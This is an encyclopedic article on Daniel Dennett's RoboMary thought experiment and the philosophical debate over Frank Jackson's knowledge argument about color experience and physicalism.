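# RoboMary: Dennett's robot reply to the knowledge argument

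## What is the knowledge argument, and why did Dennett reject it?

RoboMary is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about a robot that has never processed color. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined this robot using complete knowledge of its own workings to find out what seeing color will be like before it gets its color cameras. He was responding to the knowledge argument, which the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson put forward in the 1980s against physicalism. Physicalism, which Dennett calls materialism, is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or determined by the physical. Jackson held that someone could know every physical fact about color vision and still lack phenomenal knowledge, which is knowing what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing red.

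### Mary in the black-and-white room

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who is confined to a black-and-white room and can study the world outside only on a black-and-white screen. She specializes in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson's notion of physical information covered physics, chemistry and biology, as well as the functional role of each brain state, meaning its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Jackson thought it "just obvious" that Mary would learn something when she was let out or given a color television. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that there is more information to have and that physicalism is false. He thought she had lacked information about qualia, the felt qualities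 of experience, which some philosophers hold to be irreducible to physical or functional properties.

Jackson's paper also includes a less famous example, Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look as different to him as yellow and blue look to everyone else. Jackson argued that scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what his extra color is like. The knowledge argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone being confined, as Mary is.

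In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) answered critics and clarified two points that matter for Dennett's later reply. First, the argument is about what Mary knows, not what she can imagine. Jackson doubted that someone must have sensed red to imagine it. He argued that Mary would not know what red is like, whereas if physicalism were true, she would know without having to imagine it. Second, the argument depends on what Mary learns about other people's experiences. Before her release there were no facts about her own experience of red, so her not knowing them is no problem for physicalism. The problem is that when she sees her first ripe tomato, she learns about a feature that other people's experiences had all along. Jackson found it very hard to believe that she could have learned this earlier by drawing more logical consequences from what she knew.

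His own formal version is short. Mary knows everything physical about other people before her release; she does not know everything about them, because she learns something on her release; so some truths about people escape the physicalist story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* draws out two assumptions that this version leaves unstated. With those written in, the argument runs:

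1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical truths about color vision.
2. On her release, she learns a new truth about what it is like to see red.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, reasoning alone could not have taken her from the physical truths to the new one.
4. If physicalism is true, reasoning alone can lead from the complete physical truth to every truth about experience.
5. Therefore, physicalism is false.

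Premises 1 to 3 imply the non-deducibility claim, which is that some truths about experience cannot be deduced a priori (by reasoning alone) from all the physical truths. The argument then uses premise 4 to move from this limit on what Mary can work out to a conclusion about what the world contains.

A physicalist can accept the non-deducibility claim but reject premise 4. Water is H2O, and on a widely held view could not have been anything else, yet chemists had to discover this. Perhaps brain states likewise necessarily determine experiences, even though we can't deduce the experiences from them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson replied that the deduction seems impossible in the water case only because the description is incomplete. Nobody can deduce that water covers most of the planet from the fact that H2O does, but the deduction works once we add that H2O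 is the stuff that fills the lakes, looks clear and has little taste. A rich enough physical description should likewise let us deduce facts about experience. Dennett could avoid this dispute because he rejected premise 2.

### Physicalist replies, and Jackson's own change of mind

Most physicalists grant that Mary gains something when she leaves the room. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she gains the ability to recognize, remember and imagine red, but learns no new truth. Earl Conee held that she becomes acquainted with the experience, as a traveler gets to know a city by visiting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, the largest group holds that she gains a new way of grasping a fact she already knew. For example, a man who has forgotten that he is John may know that John is in Amsterdam, and later grasp the same fact as "I am in Amsterdam."

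Dennett denies that Mary learns anything when she is released. George Graham and Terry Horgan named this position thin materialism in their 2000 paper *Mary Mary, Quite Contrary*. Thick materialists accept that Mary is surprised or learns something, and try to defend materialism anyway. Dennett describes himself as one of the few thin materialists.

Jackson later came much closer to Dennett's view than to his own earlier one, and by the late 1990s he was a physicalist. His original position implied that qualia have no physical effects, and so had no influence on what he wrote about them. He told the interviewer James Garvey (2011), in *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, that he had come to find this very hard to believe. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argued that Mary's change from not knowing what red is like to knowing it has a purely physical causal explanation, so what she learns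 should not include anything beyond the physical. He concluded that the redness of red can in principle be deduced from physical information. He thought the opposite intuition is strong because vision delivers complicated relational information so quickly and easily that people mistake it for information about a simple intrinsic quality.

Jackson still held a view of this kind in an interview with Tony Sobrado, *Conversation with Frank Jackson* (2025). He said that seeing a surface as colored is recognizing that one's visual system represents it as having a certain place in a space of hue, saturation and brightness. Mary in her room also knows about that place, but she works it out by a complex calculation and lacks the capacity to recognize it. This view gives a physicalist a reason to believe that a deduction exists, but it leaves open how the deduction would go and whether Mary, after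 completing it, would know what red is like in the ordinary sense.

### The blue banana

Dennett had been resisting the argument since well before Jackson gave it up. In *Qualia Disqualified*, a chapter of his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, he gave the story a different ending. Mary's captors try to trick her by handing her a bright blue banana as her first colored object. She looks at it and tells them that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She explains that she already knew everything about the physical causes and effects of color vision, so she had written down exactly what impression a yellow or a blue object would make on her nervous system, and she knew what thoughts she would have in response. She is surprised that they would try such a second-rate trick, but not by the blue itself.

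Dennett claims that the usual ending, in which Mary learns something, proves nothing, because the people who find it obvious have imagined the wrong case. He does not claim to have proved that she learns nothing. The story requires Mary to have *all* the physical information. Nobody can imagine that, so readers imagine someone who knows a great deal. Dennett agrees that such a person would learn something, but says that philosophers who apply this result to Mary are "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity." He compares this to imagining that Mary is filthy rich to work out what would follow if she owned everything.

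In the 1991 chapter, Dennett sketches a method Mary could use to identify colors. She already knows, in neurophysiological terms, how each color will affect her nervous system, so she only has to find a way to identify those effects from the inside. Suppose she can tell that a color is not yellow because it doesn't set off a striking reaction that only yellow would cause in her brain. Dennett argues that anyone who accepts this should accept that she can identify the other colors too, since she knows every reaction and not only the striking ones. He compares this to the torn Jell-O box that Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed for spying, used as a password. Each half fits only the other, and the shape of the torn edge is practically impossible to guess, but an impostor with enough information about the edge could make a matching piece.

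The weak point in Dennett's argument is arguably the inference that, because Mary can recognize blue on sight, she knew beforehand what it would look like.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Mary who detects the trick with a brain scanner. She looks at the banana, examines her own brain activity, and sees that it matches that of people having blue experiences, though a minute earlier she may have had no idea what blue was like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of the reply. When Mary first thinks "so this is blue," she forms a new concept that picks out the experience by what it is like, and with it she forms beliefs she could not have held before. She can use her old knowledge to tell where the concept applies, but she did not get the concept from that knowledge.

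Martine Nida-Rümelin's example of Marianna, which the same article retells, separates the two advances. Marianna leaves a black-and-white environment for rooms full of arbitrarily colored furniture and abstract paintings, with no bananas and no sky. She now has color experiences, but when she looks at four colored slides, she can still wonder which one shows the color that other people see in a clear sky. A Mary who immediately calls the banana blue may be making both advances together.

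Dennett answered in 2005 that many readers had missed his claim, which was that Mary had figured out exactly what it would be like to see red, yellow and blue before she saw them, so she gained no new concept when she left the room. Howard Robinson had objected that knowing what one would say and how one would react is different from knowing what the experience is like. Dennett replied that nobody had yet spelled out and defended that difference. It is fair to ask for that defense, but Robinson could equally ask Dennett to show that the two kinds of knowledge are the same, since the blue banana story doesn't show it.

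### Proofs, "surely" and the ineffable

Dennett put his assertion as baldly as possible in a short dialogue with a traditional philosopher, who asks how Mary figured out what colors look like. Dennett answers that she deduced red in a 4,765-step proof, that green then took only a 300-step lemma, and that the other colors were fairly trivial extensions. The philosopher objects that there are no such proofs. Dennett asks which established fact or principle rules them out, and the philosopher replies that you obviously can't deduce what a color looks like if you have never seen one. Dennett calls this a folk theorem and asks for its scientific backing. The step counts are a joke, and he freely admits to making things up. He wants the philosopher to notice that the assumption that Mary couldn't deduce what colors look like is also unproven.

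Dennett's best example of that assumption comes from a paper by Graham and Horgan. They were criticizing Michael Tye, a thick materialist who identifies the felt character of an experience with a kind of representational content, roughly content that is available to affect beliefs and desires. They invented Mary Mary, the first Mary's daughter and a believer in Tye's theory, and argued that she has no good reason to expect any surprise on her release, because she already understands everything that experience involves according to the theory. Dennett accepts all of this and is happy to count Tye as a thin materialist. But Graham and Horgan then write, "Surely, we submit, she should be both surprised and delighted," and conclude that Tye's theory leaves something out.

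Dennett thinks the word "surely" should make readers suspicious, because philosophers so often use it in place of an argument. Graham and Horgan do give a reason for their confidence, which is that Mary Mary never expected the richness of color experience, or the experiential basis of her ability to tell colors apart. But the dispute is about whether color experience has any richness that she could not have anticipated. Dennett thinks Graham and Horgan have the order backwards, and that the abilities to recognize and discriminate colors produce an illusory belief in some intrinsic quality behind them.

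Dennett is right that the knowledge argument presupposes the point in dispute, but it is less clear that this counts against Jackson. Jackson had conceded in 1986 that his premises were highly plausible but not demonstrable, and he thought this was about as good an objection as anyone could expect in this area of philosophy. Dennett wants an argument from premises that everybody can accept. Few arguments about the mind would meet that standard, and Dennett's own claim about the capacities would not.

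William Lycan tried to supply an argument in a personal message that Dennett printed. Lycan wrote that knowledge of what it is like to see blue is ineffable, or at least very hard to put into words, so people end up saying "It's like . . . this." He added that nobody can use a body of impersonal science to deduce something ineffable, or something that only a pointing word like "this" can express.

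Dennett answers that a few well-chosen words can prepare someone who has never seen or touched a triangle to recognize one at first sight, so Jackson would not have gotten far with a story about Mary the geometer. Novelists have had some success at conveying Paris by moonlight in a few thousand words. Dennett asks why a few million words, or a few billion, could not convey red, since Mary can presumably read a ten-billion-word treatise as easily as other people read a sentence. Lycan's remark shows that describing red is very hard, but the knowledge argument works only if it is impossible.

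This works as a reply to Lycan, but an opponent can object that the length of the description was never the problem. Words can capture a triangle because a triangle is just a structure of sides and angles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a related argument against physicalism, whose premise is that physical accounts explain only structure and function, and that explaining these is not enough to explain consciousness. If that is true, another billion words of the same sort will not help Mary. But the premise is a large theoretical claim, and someone who accepts it already has a case against physicalism that doesn't depend on Mary.

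### What most people think, and why Dennett needed a robot

Most people side with Jackson. In *Who knows what Mary knew?*, Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) gave members of the general US population a version of the story and asked whether Mary knows what it is like to see red before she sees it. They found that 82.1 percent said she does not, significantly more than chance. The judgment was common across demographic groups, so it does not seem to depend on training in philosophy.

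The result does not answer Dennett's challenge, because he expects people to respond this way. He objects that they are judging a Mary who knows only a lot, and surveying more people who cannot picture complete physical knowledge does not help establish what would follow from it. Daniel Stoljar raises a more careful version of this doubt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, Mary knows physical facts that nobody knows today, and some of them may be the ones that would let her deduce what red is like. In the same article's account, Tom McClelland turns the point into a dilemma. If there are independent reasons to think that a completed science would not entail the facts about experience, those reasons defeat physicalism and Mary's story is redundant. If there are no such reasons, nobody should accept her story as a refutation.

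Doubts of this kind can at most produce a draw. Dennett described his ending and Jackson's as "two little fantasies pulling in opposite directions," neither with any demonstrated authority, and admitted that he had underestimated the hold of Jackson's. A thin materialist needs more than a draw, because he claims that Mary could know in advance what red is like. When the traditionalist asked how she could do it, the only answer so far had been an invented number of steps. It is hard to say what a human Mary would do with a complete description of her own neurons, but a robot that stores colors as numbers, and can read and change those numbers, has obvious uses for such a description. Dennett therefore turned Mary into a robot to show "just how she could."

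## What does RoboMary do, step by step?

Before introducing the robot, Dennett asks whether Mary would be experiencing red if she managed to imagine it in her room. The question matters because some philosophers accept an experience requirement: a person must have had a kind of experience to know what it is like. Tye held that nobody can have a concept that picks out an experience by its felt character without having had that kind of experience. Lycan made an exception for people who hear about the experience from someone who has had it and is psychologically very similar to them. Dennett called this a startling concession, because ordinary people could then tell Mary what red is like. He noted, though, that Lycan was thinking of a Mary born color-blind, who would not be similar to them.

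### Imagining red in the room

It would be hard to keep Mary from ever experiencing color, even if she wore white gloves and had no mirrors. She could rub her closed eyes and see colored patches. Dennett tried this while writing the chapter and saw a deep indigo. She could also stimulate the color areas of her brain with magnetic pulses, or she might dream in color. Jackson assumes that her color vision works and has only lacked stimulation, so a dream could presumably trigger it as well as seeing a colored object could.

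Suppose Mary daydreams for hours and one day announces that she has stumbled on what it is like to see red. She has checked what she imagined against everything she knows about color, and it fits. Someone shows her three circles of different colors, and she immediately picks out the red one. Dennett offers two readings. On the first, Jackson was wrong, and Mary has figured out what red is like without any experience of red. On the second, imagining red was itself an experience of red, so Mary illustrates Jackson's point that she had to have the experience in order to know. Dennett thinks the second reading would reduce the debate to a fairly trivial matter of definition, since nothing could then count as knowing what it is like to see red without also counting as an experience of red.

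The puzzle is a problem for anyone who relies on the experience requirement, but less of one for Jackson. His argument is about what Mary would know without having to imagine anything, so it isn't refuted if she has to imagine red to learn what seeing it is like. Kıymaz (2020), in *A Priori Physicalism and the Knowledge Argument*, criticizes Dennett for writing as if the story said that Mary can't imagine red.

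### Swamp Mary

Dennett next describes Swamp Mary, who has neither seen nor imagined red. As she is about to leave her room, lightning hits her and happens to rearrange her brain into exactly the state that seeing her first red rose would have produced. Gabriel Love suggested the case, and Dennett tells it with open distaste for thought experiments of this kind. The name comes from Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of Davidson that a lightning strike in a swamp creates by chance.

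The lightning gives her the dispositions and abilities that an experience of a rose would have left behind, without making her hallucinate one. When she walks out a few seconds later and sees a real rose, she reacts as if it were her second or her hundredth. She may seem to remember seeing one before, though that memory is false.

Swamp Mary plausibly knows what red is like before she sees the rose. People don't lose this knowledge whenever they stop seeing or imagining red. In *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, Alter defends the knowledge argument against Dennett, but he says it seems reasonable to credit Swamp Mary with this knowledge because her state closely resembles his own when he is neither seeing nor imagining red.

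Mandik (2008), in *Swamp Mary's revenge*, uses the term "deviant" for someone who knows what an experience is like without having had it. Mandik's Swamp Mary is a new being who comes into existence by accident, in the same physical state as a Mary who has seen red and is no longer looking at it. Some philosophers, including Davidson, have doubted that a new duplicate could mean anything by its words. Dennett's version is easier to defend because his Swamp Mary is the original Mary, who has spent a lifetime learning and talking.

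Dennett concludes that the experience requirement may be true in fact but is not logically necessary. He then drops Swamp Mary because she owes her knowledge to luck. He wants a Mary who gains the same knowledge "by good hard work," using what she knows about color, and the robot is his example.

### The robot that colorizes its own input

RoboMary is a Mark 19, a standard robot model that normally sees in color. This one has black-and-white cameras, but the rest of its hardware is ready for color. The cameras keep it from seeing color, as Mary's room was meant to do for her, so the robot can go anywhere and read anything. Dennett thinks Jackson's story would have been cleaner if Mary had worn black-and-white camcorders over her eyes, since the shadows and different shades of white in even a black-and-white room carry some color information.

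While the robot waits for its color cameras, it prepares as follows:

1. It learns everything about the color vision of Mark 19s. It can bring colored objects into its cell, along with Mark 19s that see in color, and compare their responses, internal and external, with its own.
2. It learns the code that all Mark 19s use for color, which covers a million shades.
3. It writes software that colorizes the picture from its cameras, much as Ted Turner's cable network colorized old films. When the robot looks at a ripe banana, the software looks up the usual code numbers for ripe bananas and inserts them at the right points in every frame.
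4. It checks its color registers, the memory cells that briefly hold the code for each point it sees or imagines. It compares the numbers there with those in other Mark 19s that are looking at the same objects through color cameras, and corrects its software where they differ.

Then the robot gets its color cameras. It switches off its colorizing software, looks around and notices nothing new. It even has to check that the new cameras are installed. Dennett concludes that the robot already knew exactly what seeing colors would be like.

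The software gives things their usual colors, so it would turn the blue banana from Dennett's earlier story yellow. That doesn't matter here, because the robot is trying to find out what yellow is like and doesn't need to detect which things are yellow.

The more serious problem is that the robot seems to have been seeing in color for some time before its cameras arrived. Dennett raises this himself, and asks whether the software is just the robot's version of rubbing its eyes. He replies that Mary may use her imagination in any way she likes, and that the robot is doing the same, since it adds no hardware. But he also describes the robot as giving itself "premature color experiences." Anyone who counts imagining red as experiencing it can say that RoboMary found out what colors are like in the usual way, only earlier than planned. (Others will deny that a robot could have color experiences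 at all, which Dennett thinks simply assumes that materialism is false.)

### Locked RoboMary

Dennett therefore tells the story again with a robot that cannot give itself color experiences. In Locked RoboMary, the codes for white, black and all the grays between them are numbers below 1,000. A subroutine filters the value of any other shade out of the color registers, and the robot can't break the security on this subroutine. The robot uses the same registers for seeing and imagining, so it can't see or imagine red. Dennett says he doesn't know how anyone could impose such a clear-cut restriction on a human Mary.

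The robot still has all its knowledge of color vision, and it uses a few terabytes of spare memory to build a model of itself without the lock. It builds this model from the outside, as it would model another robot, and uses the model to figure out how it would react to every possible color.

Dennett illustrates the procedure with a ripe tomato. When the robot puts the tomato in front of its cameras, its registers take on middling gray values. It works out from the shading that the tomato bulges, and learns by touch that it is soft. It looks up the normal color of tomatoes in an encyclopedia, and it knows that a red object would produce these gray readings in this light. Hundreds or thousands of other internal settings also change in response to what the robot sees. Dennett calls this total reaction state A. He stresses its size because researchers usually follow only one or two effects of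 a perception and seldom ask what he calls the Hard Question, "And Then What Happens?"

The model, by contrast, first goes into the state that any normal Mark 19 would go into on seeing a red tomato, and then into state B, the total reaction Locked RoboMary would have had if its color system had been unlocked. The robot notes every difference between states A and B, then changes its own settings until it is in state B.

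Dennett gives no figures for this, so the numbers in the following example are only illustrative. Suppose that the register for one point on the tomato is stuck at 412, a middling gray, and that in an unlocked Mark 19 it would hold 650,200, a red. Suppose also that each later setting runs from 0 to 10. Elsewhere in the book, Dennett lists naming, bodily arousal and attention among the separate effects that colors have on people. Four settings of this sort might look like this:

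| Later setting | State A | State B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to call the tomato red from its look alone | 0 | 9 | +9 |
| Arousal | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Pull on attention when the tomato hangs among green leaves | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| Readiness to say that an equally bright green pepper looks the same color | 9 | 1 | −8 |

The robot reads the State B column off its model, in which the register holds 650,200. It subtracts its own values to get the changes, then applies those changes to itself. Its readiness to call the tomato red rises from 0 to 9, and its readiness to match the tomato with the pepper falls from 9 to 1. It never puts 650,200 into its own register, where the lock would remove it, and that register holds 412 throughout.

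### What state B is

State B is the state that a color experience normally causes in a robot exactly like this one. Dennett stipulates that it is neither a color experience nor an episode of imagining color. As Kıymaz puts it, Dennett's character enters the state of knowing what it is like to see red, rather than the state of experiencing red. Alter also takes B to be purely dispositional and assumes there is nothing it is like to be in it. Swamp Mary has the human equivalent of state B after the lightning strike.

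The tomato example makes this stipulation harder to accept. State A consists of temporary reactions to a tomato in plain view. If state B is its exact counterpart, it includes the arousal and the pull on attention that go with looking at something red. Dennett thinks the felt richness of color experience is made up of reactions and dispositions like these, so it isn't clear how he can say that a robot with all of them isn't experiencing red.

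Dennett's position is easier to defend if state B covers only what would remain after someone took the tomato away. In the example, state B would then include the readiness to call such things red and to tell them from green peppers, but not the arousal or the pull on attention. This would also avoid the practical problem of a register that still reads gray and would presumably keep pushing the other settings back toward state A.

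The model is another possible source of color experience. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. On that view, a running model that is accurate in every detail may itself be seeing red. Dennett doesn't discuss this possibility in the chapter. Even if the model does see red, it wouldn't follow that the robot has had the experience, because the robot only reads numbers off the model, just as Mary could read them off a scan of someone else's brain.

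The table below compares the four characters, taking Dennett's stipulation about state B as given and Mary's story as Jackson told it.

| Character | Any color experience before the first real sight of color? | How does she or it come to know what red is like? | What happens at the first real sight of color? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | No | By seeing something red | She learns something |
| Swamp Mary | No | Lightning happens to put her brain into the right state | She reacts as if she had seen red before |
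| RoboMary with colorizing software | Yes, by putting color codes into its own registers | By writing the software and checking it against other robots | It notices nothing new |
| Locked RoboMary | No, though its model may have one | By comparing states A and B and putting itself into B | It is not surprised |

Dennett concludes that Locked RoboMary ends up knowing exactly what the colorizing robot knew, and that nothing will surprise it when it gets color cameras and an unlocked color system. He adds that the finished model could take over from the locked system, as a computer takes over from the hero's brain in his story "Where Am I?" This does not help him, because a robot that ran its vision through the model would presumably be seeing in color, and would then face the same objection as the colorizing robot.

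Dennett's argument is stronger without the spare system. Locked RoboMary then ends up in the same kind of state as Swamp Mary, without having experienced red. It gets there by using its knowledge, whereas the lightning that changed Swamp Mary would have had the same effect on someone who knew nothing about color vision. The robot therefore supports Dennett's argument more than Swamp Mary did only if using knowledge to adjust one's own settings is a way of figuring out what red is like.

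## Does RoboMary work out what red is like, or only put herself in the state of knowing it?

Alter accepts almost everything in Dennett's story about Locked RoboMary. He grants that the robot ends up knowing what red is like without having experienced it, so such knowledge doesn't require the experience. But he thinks the knowledge argument survives, because the robot gets this knowledge by changing its own settings until it is in the state of a robot that knows, rather than by deducing it from the physical facts.

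### A proof and a shortcut

The knowledge argument depends on the non-deducibility claim, which rules out learning what red is like by deduction. The claim doesn't imply that experience is the only other way to learn it. Nobody can work out a neighbor's PIN from arithmetic, for example, but there are several ways to get it. Alter argues that characters who know what red is like without having seen it threaten the claim only if one of them deduced it.

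Alter illustrates the difference with two ways of learning that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. In the first, you prove it from Euclid's axioms. In the second, a neuroscientist from the future gives you a device that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows the sum, but it works only if you first think about Euclid's axioms for a few seconds. You need the axioms both times, but you deduce the sum from them only in the first case. Alter thinks that Locked RoboMary is more like the person with the device. He considers its method little better than unlocking its color system.

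Alter accepts that people can deduce what some experiences are like. In David Hume's example, someone has never seen a particular shade of blue but has seen all the shades around it. Alter thinks this person could deduce what the missing shade is like by combining what they know about those shades. Someone who has seen red, white and blue separately might likewise deduce what an American flag looks like from a detailed description. But these people already know what some colors are like, and Mary doesn't.

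### Dennett's reply

Alter and Sven Walter put this objection to Dennett while he was drafting his 2007 essay. In the reply that Alter quotes, Dennett said he didn't see why deduction was what mattered. He thought the objection assumed an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other kinds of "knowledgeable self-enlightenment."

This has some merit. Every deduction changes the brain of the person who makes it, and the robot picks out state B (the total reaction it would have had to a red tomato with its color system unlocked) by understanding its own workings, not by accident. But as the trapezoid example shows, the robot's method still lacks something that a proof has. Each step of a proof gives you a reason to believe the next, whereas in that example thinking about the axioms only makes the device work.

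Kıymaz gives two examples of what happens if we ignore this difference. In one, Mary knows which brain state goes with believing that 2 + 2 = 5 and puts herself into it. By Dennett's standard, she has deduced a necessary falsehood from true premises. Dennett could answer that this isn't enlightenment, because state B is a state of knowledge and the arithmetical state is not. But the robot could know that B is the state of someone who knows what red is like and still have to enter B to find out what that person knows.

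In Kıymaz's other example, people have immaterial souls, and laws of nature match each experience to a brain state. Physicalism is false in that world, yet Mary could still learn what red is like by putting her brain into the right state. A dualist can therefore accept everything that happens in the robot's story.

Many physicalists deny that their view requires all other truths to be deducible from the physical ones. Alter thinks it arguably does, because if the physical truths necessitate all the others, something has to ground that necessity. But Dennett was attacking the claim that Mary learns something she could not have deduced, so he can hardly treat deduction as irrelevant.

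Dennett also offered the example of Rosemary, a daughter of Mary who has normal color vision and knows as much science as her mother. Rosemary finds it hard to imagine not yet knowing what red is like because, it seems, she has "too much knowledge." Dennett calls this a psychological obstacle to her imagination, not a gap in her knowledge. Alter agrees that this could happen to Rosemary, but can't see how it casts doubt on the distinction between deduction and other ways of finding out. Dennett may mean that RoboMary's inability to imagine red is also just a psychological obstacle. Alter replies that he objected to how the robot got around that inability, not to the inability itself.

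### What state B contains

Alter turns the objection into a dilemma for any story of this kind. If the state that the character enters already contains the information about what red is like, the character cheats by entering it, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how entering it would help. Alter thinks state B contains the information, even though there is nothing it is like to be in B. A Mary who doesn't know what red is like should be just as puzzled about what someone in state B knows.

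Dennett would deny that state B contains any information beyond its physical and functional settings, all of which the robot had already read off its model. But this reply raises the question of why the robot has to change itself, since by then it has listed every difference between its actual state and state B. Dennett writes that it can now know what seeing a red tomato is like "because she has managed to put herself into" that state. Either the list was enough for the robot to know this, and the adjustment was unnecessary, or the robot got something from the adjustment that it hadn't deduced.

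Dennett could say that RoboMary gained an ability but no new information. That would bring him close to Lewis and Nemirow, who say the same about Mary on her release. He would add, though, that the robot can gain the ability without seeing red. He would then need a different reason for saying that Mary gains nothing when she leaves the room.

Dennett's theory of consciousness also makes it harder for him to say that a robot in state B isn't experiencing red. Elsewhere in *Sweet Dreams*, he compares consciousness to fame. A novelist whose television appearance and magazine cover are canceled because of an earthquake was only potentially famous, since fame "is the normal aftermath" rather than its cause. He thinks the same is true of consciousness, and state B is by definition the normal aftermath of seeing red.

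A physicalist could use the robot more modestly. Alter mentions the view that the truth about red follows from the physical truths, but that Mary can't deduce it because she lacks a concept she needs. State B might give the robot this concept, and it could work out the rest by reasoning. Alter reports that David Chalmers doubts the concept would be enough, because even with it and a complete physical description of bats or Martians, Mary would not automatically know whether they had experiences of that kind.

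### Can the robot know what it cannot imagine?

The lock also stops the robot from imagining red, so one might doubt that it knows what red is like, even after all its work.

Alter's answer depends on the difference between having this knowledge and having access to it, which means being able to imagine, recognize or remember the experience. His example is John, who is like Mary except that he has seen red. A brain injury leaves John unable to imagine, recognize or remember red, but he later recovers these abilities in a hospital room that contains nothing red. Alter asks why John would recover the abilities for red rather than those for green unless he had kept his knowledge of what red is like throughout. He borrows this reasoning from Noam Chomsky, who argued that some people who lose and then regain the use of their language must have known it all along.

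Locked RoboMary resembles John in this respect. When someone unlocks its color system, it will recognize red without first seeing an example, so whatever explains this must already be in place. Alter also considers a Swamp Mary with an injury like John's. She has never seen red and can't use what the lightning gave her, but he counts her as knowing what red is like too. He compares a person in this condition to a glass wrapped in packing material, which is still fragile even though the packing would keep it from breaking.

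Nemirow objects that knowing what an experience is like is notably immediate, and that knowledge a person couldn't access would be something quite different. Alter replies that if the knowledge is at least partly stored information, an injury can block access to it, as it can to other memories. He concedes that much of this dispute may be about the word "knowledge." Dennett should welcome Alter's reply, because without it RoboMary would know what red is like only after the lock was removed.

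### Robinson's charges

Howard Robinson's first objection, from 1993, was that Dennett's blue banana example confuses general with particular knowledge, as Kıymaz reports it. Jackson's Mary knows the science of color vision, but it doesn't follow that she knows what her own neurons are doing at a given moment. She would need to know this to recognize blue by its effects on her brain.

Robinson (2016), in *Dennett's denial of Mary's ignorance*, repeats this charge and adds others. The charge damages the banana story more than the robot story, because Dennett explicitly lets the robot inspect its own registers. It also matters little to the wider argument, because the non-deducibility claim covers all the physical truths, including those about Mary's own brain. If adding these truths let her deduce what red is like, the claim would still be false.

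Robinson's more serious charge is that Dennett confuses putting Mary into the physical state of someone who has seen red with her working out from science alone what seeing red would be like. This is close to Alter's objection, but it doesn't depend on a definition of deduction, so Robinson considers Dennett's doubts about pure deduction irrelevant, according to the master's thesis *The Knowledge Argument and Howard Robinson’s 2016 case*. Similarly, a doctor who takes a drug to find out how it feels may use a great deal of pharmacology to choose the drug and the dose, but she hasn't worked out the feeling from the pharmacology.

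Robinson also thinks that Dennett has no use for Mary's scientific knowledge if mental states are only dispositions. The same thesis describes Robinson's Extremely Observant Mary, who knows no special science but is very good at noticing how people react to colors. If knowing what red is like were just knowing the reactions, she should know it as well as the scientist does. Dennett has a good answer, which is that the reactions he has in mind include hundreds or thousands of internal changes that nobody can observe in conversation.

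### Mandik's defense

Mandik thinks Alter has made things too easy for opponents of physicalism. If Mary learns something on her release, there must be an explanation of why she didn't know it before. The only plausible one Mandik can find is the experience requirement, but deviants such as Swamp Mary show that this requirement is false. Mandik concludes that we should give up the claim that Mary learns something, because nothing is left to explain why she didn't already know it.

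There are other explanations, however. A dualist can say that physical descriptions convey only structure and function, and that what red is like is neither. A physicalist can say that knowing what red is like requires a change in the brain that a lightning strike or seeing red can cause, but reading and reasoning can't. Either would explain why Mary is ignorant and Swamp Mary isn't. Both need further defense, but Mandik's argument works only if there are no serious alternatives.

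Mandik then asks how anything in a deviant's brain could be about red experience in the first place. He considers four accounts of how a mental state represents something:

- **Quotation:** the state contains a sample of the experience, as a carpet sample has the color of the carpet.
- **Actual cause:** an experience of red was among the causes of the state.
- **Descriptive isomorphism:** the parts of the state are arranged in a way that matches the parts of what it represents.
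- **Nomological:** a law of nature connects states of this kind with red experiences, even if no such experience caused this particular state.

Mandik rules out the first two accounts for Swamp Mary, who has neither a sample nor a past experience of red. His target is an anti-physicalist who believes that qualia are simple and have no physical effects. If the quality of red is simple, it has no parts for the third account to match. The fourth account normally requires the thing represented to have effects, which these qualia don't, but the anti-physicalist could say that the brain states they depend on have the effects instead. Mandik replies that nobody could know the laws connecting brain states to qualia. Even if one person repeatedly found that a certain brain state came with a vivid red, the same state might give everyone else a slightly faded red.

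Physicalists can use either of the last two accounts, which gives them an advantage here. But the argument affects only opponents who hold this particular combination of views, and a dualist who thinks that qualia affect the brain can escape it. It also doesn't show that RoboMary deduces anything. And the anti-physicalist can say that the laws only have to hold, whether or not anyone knows them. Mandik's next argument partly answers this objection.

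### From what a deviant knows to what Mary can deduce

Let D be a complete description, in purely physical terms, of a deviant's current state. Let Q be the truth about what it is like to see red, of the form "seeing red is like such-and-such." Mandik argues as follows:

1. D implies that the deviant knows Q.
2. If someone knows Q, then Q is true.
3. So D implies Q.
4. So what red is like is deducible from physical truths.

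He calls this the factivity argument, after the principle in step 2 that people can know only what is true. Step 3 follows from the first two, but whether step 4 follows depends on what "implies" means. Mandik begins with material implication, on which D implies Q unless D is true and Q is false. This is far too weak, because if Q is true, then any statement materially implies it, including "Paris is in France," and nobody can deduce what red is like from that.

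| Meaning of "D implies Q" | Who can accept it? | Does it follow that Mary could deduce Q? |
|---|---|---|
| It is not the case that D is true and Q is false | Anyone who accepts both D and Q | No |
| D could not have been true without Q being true | Physicalists | No |
| Reasoning alone leads from D to Q | Physicalists who reject the non-deducibility claim | Yes |

The second meaning would be enough to challenge dualism, but not to establish step 4. Many physicalists accept that the physical facts necessitate what seeing red is like but deny that it can be deduced from them, as with water and H2O. Chalmers (2004), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, counts these physicalists among those who accept that Mary gains new factual knowledge.

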